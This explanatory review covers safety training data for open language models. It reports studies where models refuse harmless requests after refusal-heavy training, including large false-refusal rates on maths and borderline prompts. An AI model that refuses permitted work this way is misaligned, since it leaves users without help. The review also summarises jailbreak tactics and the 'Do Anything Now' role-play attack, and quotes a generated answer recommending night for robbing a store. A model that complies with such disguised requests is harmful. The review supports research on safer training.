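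### Nous Research's Hermes models

Nous Research, an American AI company, used refusal filtering in a much larger recipe for its Hermes models. Its 2024 report on Hermes 3 lists removing refusals among the data filters. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) say in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* that Hermes 4 kept a significant portion of the Hermes 3 data. They trained the new models, which they describe as "neutrally-aligned", on about 5 million examples, compared with Zephyr's 200,000 dialogues and 64,000 preference pairs.

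Nous Research's method of generating new data probably discourages refusals too. For much of the data, one model turned passages from web pages into tasks and another wrote the answers. A judge model then graded each answer, usually on coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. The system revised failing answers until they passed, and discarded examples that reached a limit without passing. A refusal would probably fail on relevance, much as it would get a low rating for instruction-following in UltraFeedback.

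Some refusals could still have entered the data, because Nous Research took some answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose training included a safety reward model. Nous Research checked many other answers with programs that test whether a task was done correctly. Like the checks in Tülu 3's RL stage, these programs don't reward refusals.

Teknium and colleagues tested the result on RefusalBench, Nous Research's own set of 166 prompts in 32 categories. Models earn points for answering in most categories, but for refusing in three. "Neutral" here therefore means refusing far fewer kinds of requests, and Nous Research still had to decide which ones.

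### Adding safety data to a Zephyr-style recipe

Hugging Face's 2024 experiment came close to the missing test of Zephyr's recipe. Its researchers adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. They took about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and used Mistral 7B Instruct for three steps:

1. Answer the prompt.
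2. Criticise the answer under a principle, such as whether it encourages a crime.
3. Rewrite the answer to remove the problem.

Half of the prompts were paired with the rewritten answers and used for SFT. The other half became preference pairs, with the rewritten answer as chosen and the original as rejected. The researchers then trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat plus the new SFT data. Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* lists both UltraFeedback and the new pairs as DPO data for the released model.

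During the rewriting step, the model sometimes failed to identify harm in its own answers and added phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the researchers wrote example conversations for it to follow.

The finished models were tested on ten held-out prompts, with and without a safety prompt. Another test used a jailbreak, a prompt telling the model to play a character that can "Do Anything Now". The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided undesirable content.

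| Training | Plain prompt | Safety prompt | Jailbreak | Jailbreak and safety prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No constitution data, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitution data, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitution data, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

On plain prompts, the two models trained with SFT and DPO differed in five cases, and the one with constitution data did better in all five. If neither model were safer, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. The result is encouraging, but the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the models may do worse on other kinds of request.

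The safety prompt didn't help the model trained without constitution data, although Mistral had reported that its model refused every harmful question when given its own safety prompt. The two tests used different models, system prompts and questions. The results may also differ because Mistral's public training data included enough refusals for the model to learn to follow a safety instruction, while Zephyr's filtered data did not. A developer who plans to rely on a system prompt would need to check that the model responds to it.

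The test has no harmless prompts, so it can't detect false refusals, and this is its biggest weakness. There are signs that the constitution data taught some false refusals. In one of the example conversations written to guide the rewriting, a user asks for ideas to prank a boss. The first answer includes serious fraud, such as emails in the boss's name asking for money. The rewritten answer removes the fraud but suggests no harmless pranks, and warns instead that pranks can damage relationships.

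With 15% of the constitution data added, the model's helpfulness score on MT-Bench after SFT rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, and it kept rising as the researchers added more. The researchers suspected that the model was learning general skills from Mistral 7B Instruct, which wrote the new answers. After DPO, the scores varied more but showed no significant loss. A user later reported on GitHub that the released constitution models did not reach the published MT-Bench scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

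That first gain probably came from very little safety data. Hugging Face gives 15% as about 32,000 examples, but the SFT half had only 21,300, and 15% of that is about 3,200. Added to 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, those examples would make up 1.6% of the mix.

The researchers also changed two principles to produce sarcastic refusals in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. After SFT and DPO, this version avoided undesirable content on all ten plain prompts and on nine of the ten with the jailbreak. Its training data was less reliable. In one generated example, the user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the answer mocks the user but then recommends night because fewer people are around.

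## What is in Tulu 3's safety subset, and what changed when it was removed?

Tülu 3, from November 2024, compares models with and without safety data on a much larger scale than Hugging Face's ten-prompt comparison. Three safety datasets supply 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT stage, or 11.8%. When Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without them, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and its average on eleven other tests fell by about half a point.

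| Dataset | SFT prompts | Share of the stage | Contents |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% | Requests a model shouldn't simply obey, most of them not dangerous in kind |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 5.3% | Direct and adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 5.3% | Synthetic, real and human-written prompts, harmful and harmless |

Much of this data teaches the model to answer, because all three datasets include harmless requests that resemble ones it should decline.

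### CoCoNot: when not to do what the user asks

CoCoNot builds on *The Art of Saying No*, a 2024 paper by Brahman and colleagues that sorts the requests a model shouldn't simply obey into categories. Lambert and colleagues name five:

- Unsafe requests ask for help with something harmful.
- Incomplete requests leave out something the model needs or rest on a false assumption, such as a question about the current king of France.
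- Unsupported requests call for something the model can't do, such as playing a song.
- Indeterminate requests have no settled answer, such as which religion is true.
- Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking what it ate for breakfast.

For most of these, a good reply isn't a safety refusal. The model might ask for the missing detail, correct the assumption, or explain that it has no body. Some of the prompts in Tülu 3's safety subset come from existing collections, including WildChat's real conversations, and OpenAI's GPT models generated others.

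CoCoNot also has contrasting prompts, which look like requests from these categories but should get a normal answer. For example, a text model can't play a song, but it can explain the song's chords. Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped prevent false refusals, but they give no figures for the effect.

### WildJailbreak: four kinds of prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how WildJailbreak's makers produced about 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts fall into four cells.

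| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 prompts, such as a request for a list of undercover agents working abroad | 50,050 prompts, such as a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi |
| Adversarial | 82,728 prompts, such as one that claims a patient has consented to a memory study and asks for her therapy records | 78,706 prompts, such as a question about prejudice against left-handed people, wrapped in code words |

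GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 risk categories, and the harmless ones share alarming words or sensitive subjects with them. GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal for each harmful prompt and a full answer for each harmless one.

The researchers based the adversarial prompts on tactics used by real users. From conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public chat logs, they kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set and found about 5,700 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the request as a joke. GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote the direct prompts using two to seven tactics chosen at random. When the direct prompt was harmful, filters discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer dangerous.

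Each adversarial harmful prompt was paired with the refusal GPT-3.5 had written for its direct version, so the model learns to give the same reply whether or not the request is disguised. The adversarial harmless prompts were paired with ordinary answers, which teach the model not to refuse a prompt just because it is disguised.

The researchers tested the cells by training the Llama 2 7B base model on general data with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first two columns below show unsafe compliance, and the last two show false refusals.

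| Part of WildJailbreak added | Direct harmful (HarmBench) | Adversarial harmful | Direct harmless (XSTest) | Adversarial harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four cells | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

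Training on direct prompts alone gives little protection against adversarial ones. Leaving out the harmless prompts causes false refusals that XSTest can't detect. The false refusal rate on XSTest is only 1.2 points higher than with all four cells, or three prompts in 250, but on adversarial harmless prompts it rises from 1.6% to 54.4%. The model has apparently learned to refuse anything that reads like a jailbreak.

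The adversarial test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the lowest error rates probably overstate how well the method works. But the full dataset also cut the success rate of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.0%, even though those prompts came from a different source.

Older public safety data did much worse. A model trained on a mixture that included Anthropic's preference data and the Safe RLHF data gave harmful answers to 66.0% of HarmBench prompts, more than a model trained with no safety data. The researchers suspect that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often only the better of two poor ones, and so a bad example to imitate in SFT. This gives some support to the Zephyr team's view that good safety data was hard to produce.

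Tülu 3 uses 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts. If they keep the original proportions, about 24,600 of them are harmless.

### WildGuardMix: classifier data with new answers

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe WildGuardMix, a dataset they built to train the WildGuard classifier, which labels answers in Tülu 3's safety tests.

Its training prompts come from four sources. GPT-4 wrote direct prompts, using narrow topics such as body shaming to generate the harmful ones. The harmless ones include a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby-Dick*. The researchers then made adversarial versions using WildJailbreak's method, and added 1,888 prompts from real chat logs and 9,491 from older human-written safety datasets. A little over half of all the prompts are harmful.

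Training a classifier requires examples of both refusal and compliance, so the main synthetic set pairs each of 17,821 prompts with one answer of each kind. The researchers generated the answers by adding an instruction to refuse or comply and sending the prompts to several models, including three Dolphin models from Eric Hartford's uncensored family. GPT-4 checked whether the answers refused or complied as intended.

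WildGuardMix's original answers would make bad SFT examples, because half of those paired with harmful prompts give the help requested. Another 48,783 prompts have no answer. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new answers, but the only reason they give is that weaker models had written the old ones. That reason would also apply to WildJailbreak's GPT-3.5 answers, but WildGuardMix is the only safety dataset they name as an example.

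If GPT-4o refused a harmless prompt and no filter caught the mistake, Tülu 3 trained on a false refusal.

### What happened without the safety data

Lambert and colleagues removed the safety data, WildChat, the maths data and the persona data from the SFT mix, one at a time. The persona data consists of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented characters. The counts below assume that they removed every dataset of each type, and the persona and maths data overlap.

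| Data left out | Prompts left out | Safety average | Mean of the other eleven scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Safety | 110,983 | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Persona | 284,919 | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Maths | 334,252 | 93.5 | 55.0 |

Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it changes the safety score and little else. The table supports this, since removing the safety data affected the other scores less than any other removal did.

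Without the safety data, reading comprehension fell by 1.9 points, instruction-following by 1.8, and the two coding tests by 1.7 and 1.8, while one of the two maths scores rose by 1.1. On five tests that the team had held out during development, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +0.3, and the 0.7-point drop corresponds to one coding problem out of 148. Removing the safety data did not raise these scores on average, as it should have if the data had been crowding out other skills.

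### What one run per condition can show

Each row of the table comes from one training run, so some of the differences could be luck. Lambert and colleagues also trained the full version with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The average of the twelve scores ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. The safety score would have to move by 3.6 points to change that average by 0.3 on its own, so a fall of 18.4 points is very unlikely to be luck.

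The half-point fall in the other scores is harder to interpret because the full model in the table is the best of the five seeds. A model picked for its high scores will tend to beat a single new run even if removing the safety data has no effect. Lambert and colleagues ran the removal experiment only at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, the average varied from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds, so a half-point effect would be very hard to detect.

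Tulu 3 removed the three datasets together, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters most. It also doesn't separate unsafe compliance from false refusals. Most of the safety tests reward only refusal, so the drop in the safety score must largely reflect more unsafe compliance, but the model may also have made fewer false refusals.

Two of the six tests are held-out parts of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, so the safety data probably looks more effective than it would on unfamiliar prompts. But these two tests are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because each score would have had to drop by about 55 points if the other four had stayed the same.

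The comparison also covers only the SFT models. Tülu 3's preference data includes prompts from the same three datasets, so the gap between finished models could be smaller.

### Why the model still scored 74.7

A model that answered every request would score about 11 on this suite, or about 18 if the two parts of WildJailbreakTest count equally. The model without the safety subset must have refused often, because even if it had scored 100 on both tests that include harmless prompts, it would have needed to refuse 62% of the prompts in the other four to reach its score.

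The model probably learned many of these refusals from the remaining data. WildChat alone supplies 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, which presumably include some refusals. Lambert and colleagues describe filtering out empty answers and answers that mention models or their developers, but don't mention filtering out refusals.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* found that such leftover refusals can greatly affect safety. The experiment removed examples containing typical refusal phrases from the SFT data of Tulu 2, Tülu 3's predecessor, and trained Llama 2 7B on the rest. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 59.1% of HarmBench prompts, up from 20.8% with the original data. On a test of hateful text about social groups, the share of toxic outputs rose from 3.3% to 65.9%. General helpfulness hardly changed. Removing the refusals had this effect even though some of them were badly flawed, declining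 at first and then complying.

Removing the safety subset from Tülu 3's SFT data lowers the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. That loss of 18.4 points is most of the 22.4-point improvement over Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Tülu 2 data, which scored 70.7. The base model is unlikely to account for the 74.7 by itself, because two other SFT models built on Llama 3 base models, RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2 8B, scored only 43.5 and 47.8 in Lambert and colleagues' comparisons.

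This evidence is indirect, since nobody has reported deleting the refusals from Tülu 3's other data and retraining.

### How ordinary data affects safety

"Orthogonal" refers only to the safety data's effect on other skills, so other data may still affect safety. Leaving out WildChat raised the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2, although a change of 2.1 points in a single run could be due to chance.

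If the rise is real, WildChat's content is a more likely cause than the larger share of safety data. Removing WildChat raises that share from 11.8% to 13.2%, while removing the maths data raises it to about 18% but lifts the safety average only to 93.5. WildChat's users include people trying to get round GPT-4's refusals, and some of them succeeded. Before cleaning, its GPT-4 conversations overlapped with 54% of the "Do Anything Now" test. Lambert and colleagues removed the matching prompts, but similar ones may remain, along with answers that comply.

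WildChat could therefore teach refusal to a model that has no other safety data and still reduce the safety of a model that does. Removing WildChat and the safety subset together would help test this. In any case, a gain of two safety points would not justify dropping WildChat, because the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 12.4 to 7.5 without it.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Follow the Gradient* that the choice of ordinary data matters. For each example in Tülu 3's SFT data, they calculated the direction in which training on it would push a small model. They compared this with the direction from training on 43,469 unsafe answers, removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, using three seeds.

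| SFT data | Attacks with an optimised suffix | Attacks over several turns | False refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of Tülu 3's | 11.7% | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Random 20% removed | 9.7% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| Closest 20% removed | 7.0% | 37.7% | 66.5% |

The first two columns show how often attacks succeeded. Both kinds of attack succeeded less often after removing the selected examples than after removing random ones, and false refusals did not clearly change compared with the full data. Some of the selected examples look harmless, such as maths solutions containing Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues warn that such patterns are only suggestive.

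The model became harder to attack even though the removed examples included 39.4% of the WildJailbreak data and 41.0% of the WildGuardMix data. Some safety examples may do harm, perhaps the full answers to harmless prompts that look like attacks. But the method may also select examples partly by subject, since a refusal to discuss a crime has a lot in common with a harmful answer about it. One removed example, a plain apology and refusal in reply to a request about illegal pornography, fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the improvement came from removing ordinary data, and keeping all the safety examples might have made the model even safer.

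## How much safety data is enough, and what does it cost?

Lambert and colleagues compared Tülu 3's full safety subset with no safety subset. Experiments with amounts in between suggest that a few thousand examples, and sometimes a few hundred, teach a model to refuse direct harmful requests, but that disguised requests take more examples. Safety data mostly causes false refusals, with little loss of other skills. These side effects depend heavily on which harmless examples accompany the refusals.

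### Llama 2: six amounts of safety data

In 2023, Meta ran an early large experiment on how the amount of safety data affects a chat model. It kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety examples. Safety examples therefore made up 0%, 0.1%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 5.3% or 10% of the whole mix. Meta trained the Llama 2 base model on each mix for two passes, following its SFT procedure. The results are therefore probably better evidence about SFT than about RL, although Meta describes the experiment as varying the safety data used in its RL stage.

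With more safety data, the mean safety score on adversarial prompts rose a lot, and the answers with the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed flat, and Meta suggested this was because it already had enough helpfulness data to protect the model's other abilities.

Meta's own reward models gave both the safety and helpfulness scores, so an answer that the safety reward model scored highly counted as safe even if a person would have found it preachy. Rare failures are also hard to see in a mean score. When Meta's researchers talked to the models, they noticed that those trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, although the helpfulness score hadn't changed.

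They then trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on two sets of harmless prompts. False refusals rose with the amount of safety data on both sets, but on the ordinary helpfulness test set the rate reached only about 0.05%, or 1 answer in 2,000. Even if each of those refusals lowered an answer's helpfulness score from 1 to 0, the mean would fall by only about 0.0005, which explains how the mean could stay flat.

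The other set had 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The false refusal rate was much higher on this set. Meta designed these prompts to be difficult, so the rate overstates what a typical user would see, but a nurse or a crime novelist probably sends more prompts like these than most people do.

### Llama 3: borderline examples and model size

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta added borderline prompts to the training data. Annotators answered them following Meta's guidelines, and Meta used a higher ratio of borderline to adversarial examples in the risk areas it found most challenging. Meta reports that SFT worked very well once it had balanced the two. Its DPO data also contained both.

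Meta trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on many mixes of safety and helpfulness data and measured unsafe compliance and false refusals for each. The smaller models needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger ones, and they ended up with a worse balance between the two errors. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The result fits the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that large reward models were less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

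A team that copies a 70-billion-parameter model's data mix for a small model would therefore probably get a model that complies with too many unsafe requests. Adding refusal examples to fix this would probably cause more false refusals than it would in the large model. Meta used different mixes for different sizes, but it didn't publish the proportions, and it measured the results on internal tests that outsiders can't rerun.

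Meta also found that safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages. Some languages benefited from safety data in other languages, while some needed more of their own. A model's overall share of safety data can look large even if one of its languages has almost none.

### How far a few thousand examples go

A common rule of thumb comes from experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in 2023. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises them as showing that when refusals make up about 5% of the SFT data, that is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The experiments used at most 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general ones.

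*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested larger amounts, adding more and more WildJailbreak data to 150,000 general examples with the refusals removed. Each model's score was the average of its success at avoiding harmful answers and at answering harmless prompts. Adding 2,000 examples, or 1.3% of the mix, already made a large difference. Scoring above 95% took up to 60,000 examples, both direct and adversarial, or 29% of the mix.

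Even larger amounts of safety data did little damage to general helpfulness. In the main run, which added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples to 300,000 general ones, the AlpacaEval score fell from 75.9% to 74.6% while the MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29. But this model also trained on more examples than the one without safety data, and half of the added examples were full answers to harmless prompts, which probably taught some general skills too.

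In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a much smaller safety set can work as well as a larger one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find features more common in safety prompts than in general ones. They picked 1,200 harmful prompts that covered as many of these features as possible for their length. The other half of the set consists of harmless prompts that a language model rewrote until a safety classifier wrongly flagged them.

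The table compares these 2,400 examples with WildJailbreak and with TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful prompts. Each figure is an average over several tests.

| Safety data | Llama 3.1: unsafe answers | Llama 3.1: false refusals | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe answers | Qwen3.5-9B: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected set, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
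| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |

Using about 109 times as much WildJailbreak data improved both rates for Llama but reduced only false refusals for Qwen. The harmful-only data had most of its effect by 2,400 examples, including most of the decline in how the models handled borderline prompts.

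The selected set's advantage on false refusals depends on the test. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting method on the one behind a dataset called FalseReject. On FalseReject's own test, their Llama model refused 10.5% of the prompts, compared with 48.7% for the model trained on all of WildJailbreak. On XSTest, which uses handwritten prompts, the model trained on the selected set refused 34.8%, compared with 6.4% for the WildJailbreak model. The saving in compute is clearer, since training took about 1 GPU-hour with the selected set and 289 with WildJailbreak.

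### Refusals alone teach a model to refuse everything

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) trained five Arabic-capable chat models only on refusals, then tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. Three of the models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 10 training steps, or 320 examples at 32 per step. The other two did so within 30 steps, or 960 examples. The models learned to refuse harmful prompts in the same few steps.

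Mixing in ordinary helpful examples restored much of the models' ability to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | 20% refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 17.7% / 92.4% | 25.8% / 94.7% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 8.6% / 79.0% | 13.3% / 86.8% |
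| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 26.1% / 93.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.0% | 32.4% / 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.8% / 92.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% |

Cutting the share of refusals in the mix from 20% to 5% reduced false refusals by 5 to 10 points in every model. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, by 2 to 4 points in four of the models and by 8 in Fanar. Both mixes made Fanar refuse fewer harmless prompts than before, but at least doubled false refusals in Llama and the two Qwen models. Zbib and colleagues aimed for 90% refusal of harmful prompts, so they chose 5% refusals for four of the models and 20% for Fanar.

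They warn that the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the amount of training also varied and they didn't test every ratio on every model. Their repeat runs support this warning. Five ALLaM models trained with 20% refusals differed only in the order of the training file, which the software may have reshuffled anyway, yet they refused between 12.2% and 25.8% of the harmless prompts. That range is wider than the gap between ALLaM's 5% and 20% results in the table.

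When Zbib and colleagues raised the target from 90% to 95% of harmful prompts refused, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points for the best versions of four models. No version of Fanar reached the target. Some of the extra refusals of harmless prompts came with very little gain in safety, because answers that weren't proper refusals were not always harmful. Human annotators found that only 25 of 44 harmful prompts without a proper refusal had received harmful help. The other answers were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

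### Which harmless examples help

If the refusals in the training data answer prompts written as attacks, ordinary helpful examples may not be enough to keep a model from refusing harmless prompts written the same way. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, models trained on disguised harmful prompts and 300,000 general examples refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data prevented this high refusal rate.

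Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tried the same remedy on models that already had safety training. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 answers to each, and kept the 2,388 that sometimes succeeded. They then trained the model on either the half that succeeded most often or a random half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. They also trained on mixed versions of these sets, which alternated each attack with a harmless prompt styled as an attack.

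| Training data | Successful attacks | Attack-styled harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random attacks, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on about 1,200 attack prompts was enough to make the model refuse a third of plain harmless requests. Mixed training reversed much of this increase, but every mixed model still refused more harmless prompts than the original did. A 3-billion-parameter model fared worse, refusing 66.2% of the attack-styled harmless prompts after mixed training on the hardest attacks. This agrees with Meta's finding about small models.

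With one-to-one mixing, false refusals were 30% or more in Gupta and colleagues' experiment but only 2.8% in the WildJailbreak experiment. Several differences in training could explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused many harmless prompts, and they trained it on a few thousand examples with no general data. The WildJailbreak experiment started from a base model and used hundreds of thousands of examples.

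An experiment by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, shows even more clearly that the kind of harmless examples used can matter more than the number. They noticed that harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, which a model can also learn to associate with refusal. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

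To fix this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. They trained an uncensored Llama 3 model on the refusals plus either 248 of these rewritten prompts with helpful answers or about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

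With Alpaca, the model refused an average of 89.6% of harmless prompts across five tests, including 95.8% of grade-school maths problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 28.5% on average and 1.0% of the maths problems. Harmful prompts succeeded 4.4% of the time on average, up from 0.5% with Alpaca, compared with 83.4% before any safety training. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot". This method can misjudge individual answers, but it is unlikely to account for the 61-point gap in average refusal rates.

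The maths result looks strange for a mix with so many ordinary examples. One likely reason is that the training formula weights the loss on harmful and harmless examples separately, so a few hundred refusals can have a strong influence no matter how many harmless examples a team adds.

### The Manacá-1B scan

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the mix in a more controlled way, using a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary SFT on 291,223 examples, they gave the model a short second round of SFT for safety, with 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and some general data.

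In an early version, the team increased the number of refusals without adding general data. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. Restoring the proportion reduced false refusals to 23.5%, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. The team then raised the number of helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra weight on crisis examples. This halved the rate to 11.8%, although the proportion of general data hardly changed.

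The team then kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed and trained six versions with general data making up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the mix. As general data rose from 10% to 60%, the safety share (the refusals) fell from 76% of the mix to 34%.

All versions with up to 30% general data refused every harmful test prompt. The refusal rate for harmful prompts was 93.8% with 40% general data, 87.5% with 50% and 93.8% with 60%. False refusals fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 8.8% with 40% and 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%.

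Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%, but they tested only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts and trained each version once. The rise in false refusals at the end of the scan is a difference of two prompts, and the dip in safety at 50% is a difference of one. The fall in false refusals from 11 prompts to 2 is more convincing. The researchers describe the scan as exploratory and propose testing 150 to 300 prompts in each category next.

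On larger test sets, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Its score on a small test of following exact instructions fell from 27.8% before the safety round to 22.2% after it, while its classification and exam scores barely changed.

### Safety shares across recipes

Recent open recipes often use far less safety data in SFT than Tülu 3. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists 2,000 safety examples for a reasoning model, alongside 2 million science examples and 1.5 million conversations. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses 4,000 safety examples from another NVIDIA model. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model that also handles images and audio, had about 16,000 refusal-style examples among 3.7 million text conversations, according to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026).

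| Recipe or experiment | Safety examples | All examples counted | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr, 2023 | None added | About 200,000 | 0% |
| Llama 2 experiment, largest amount, 2023 | About 100,000 | About 1,000,000 | 10% |
| WildJailbreak, main run, 2024 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 40% |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 2, 2025 | About 2,000 | Over 3.9 million | Under 0.06% |
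| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 2026 | About 4,000 | Over 1.6 million | Under 0.25% |
| Apertus 1.5, text only, 2026 | About 16,000 | 3,707,851 | 0.4% |
| Manacá-1B, safety round only, 2026 | 1,539 | 3,519 | 44% |
| Manacá-1B, both rounds of SFT, 2026 | 1,539 | 294,742 | 0.5% |

Manacá-1B appears twice because its refusals make up 44% of the short safety round and 0.5% of all the SFT examples. The figure for Apertus also depends on whether the total includes images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that text makes up 13.6% of the training sequences in the 8-billion-parameter model's main SFT run, which would put the safety share of that run at about 0.06%.

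Teams also count different things as safety data. Half of WildJailbreak's 200,000 examples are answers to harmless prompts, so only 20% of that mix consists of refusals. The figures for Apertus and Manacá-1B include only refusals or refusal-style answers.

Measuring the shares in tokens would change them again. Nemotron Nano 2's SFT stage used about 80 billion tokens. If its safety examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.0025% of those tokens.

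A model may have had more safety training than the share of safety data in its SFT mix suggests. General answers written by other chat models can contain refusals, as in Tülu 3's data, and a team can add safety training after SFT. For example, the Apertus recipe includes a later stage for its 8-billion-parameter model, with 8,354 prompts from a safety dataset and feedback from a judge model that applies a written charter.

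### Why a percentage alone predicts little

The same share of safety data can produce very different models, depending on which examples are chosen. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, which weakened its refusals, and added 1% safety data to counter this. Harmful prompts succeeded 59.23% of the time on average when they picked the safety examples at random, and 13.70% when they picked examples for which the model's own answer was furthest from the refusal it should have given.

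A simpler test supports their explanation. They paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, then compared training on prompts the model already refused with training on prompts it had answered unsafely. Training on the unsafely answered prompts gave better protection in all three models they tested. Adding refusals for prompts a model already refuses increases the safety share without teaching the model much. But in the mixed runs by Gupta and colleagues, training on the hardest attacks led to more false refusals of attack-styled prompts than training on random ones.

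The wording of refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety answers that only state a refusal, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals at every dataset size tested (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples). A stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is the same for every topic, so a model may easily repeat it in the wrong place, while an explanation has to fit the request.

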